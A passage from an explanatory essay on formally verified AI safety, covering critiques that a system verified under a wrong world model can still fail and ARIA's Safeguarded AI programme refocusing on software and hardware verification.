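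Later critics returned to the world model. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that tests and formal models can narrow the gap between a model and the world but cannot certify that it is closed, because any formal description of the world is another model. It allows an exception when people explicitly limit both what they want and which world they mean. The logit claim comes close to this exception, since its "world" is one type of machine. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) objects that a system verified under a wrong model can still be catastrophic. This is consistent with Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, which requires the world model to cover every relevant effect, but it shows how demanding that requirement is.

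Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the largest practical attempt, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) described dropping the programme's planned machine-learning track and extending its mathematical tools to software and hardware verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the expected first applications. The agency presents the change as a larger ambition, but it also fits the critics' view that the approach works best where people can write precise specifications. Work on microelectronics could help with the hardware models that the logit claim still lacks.
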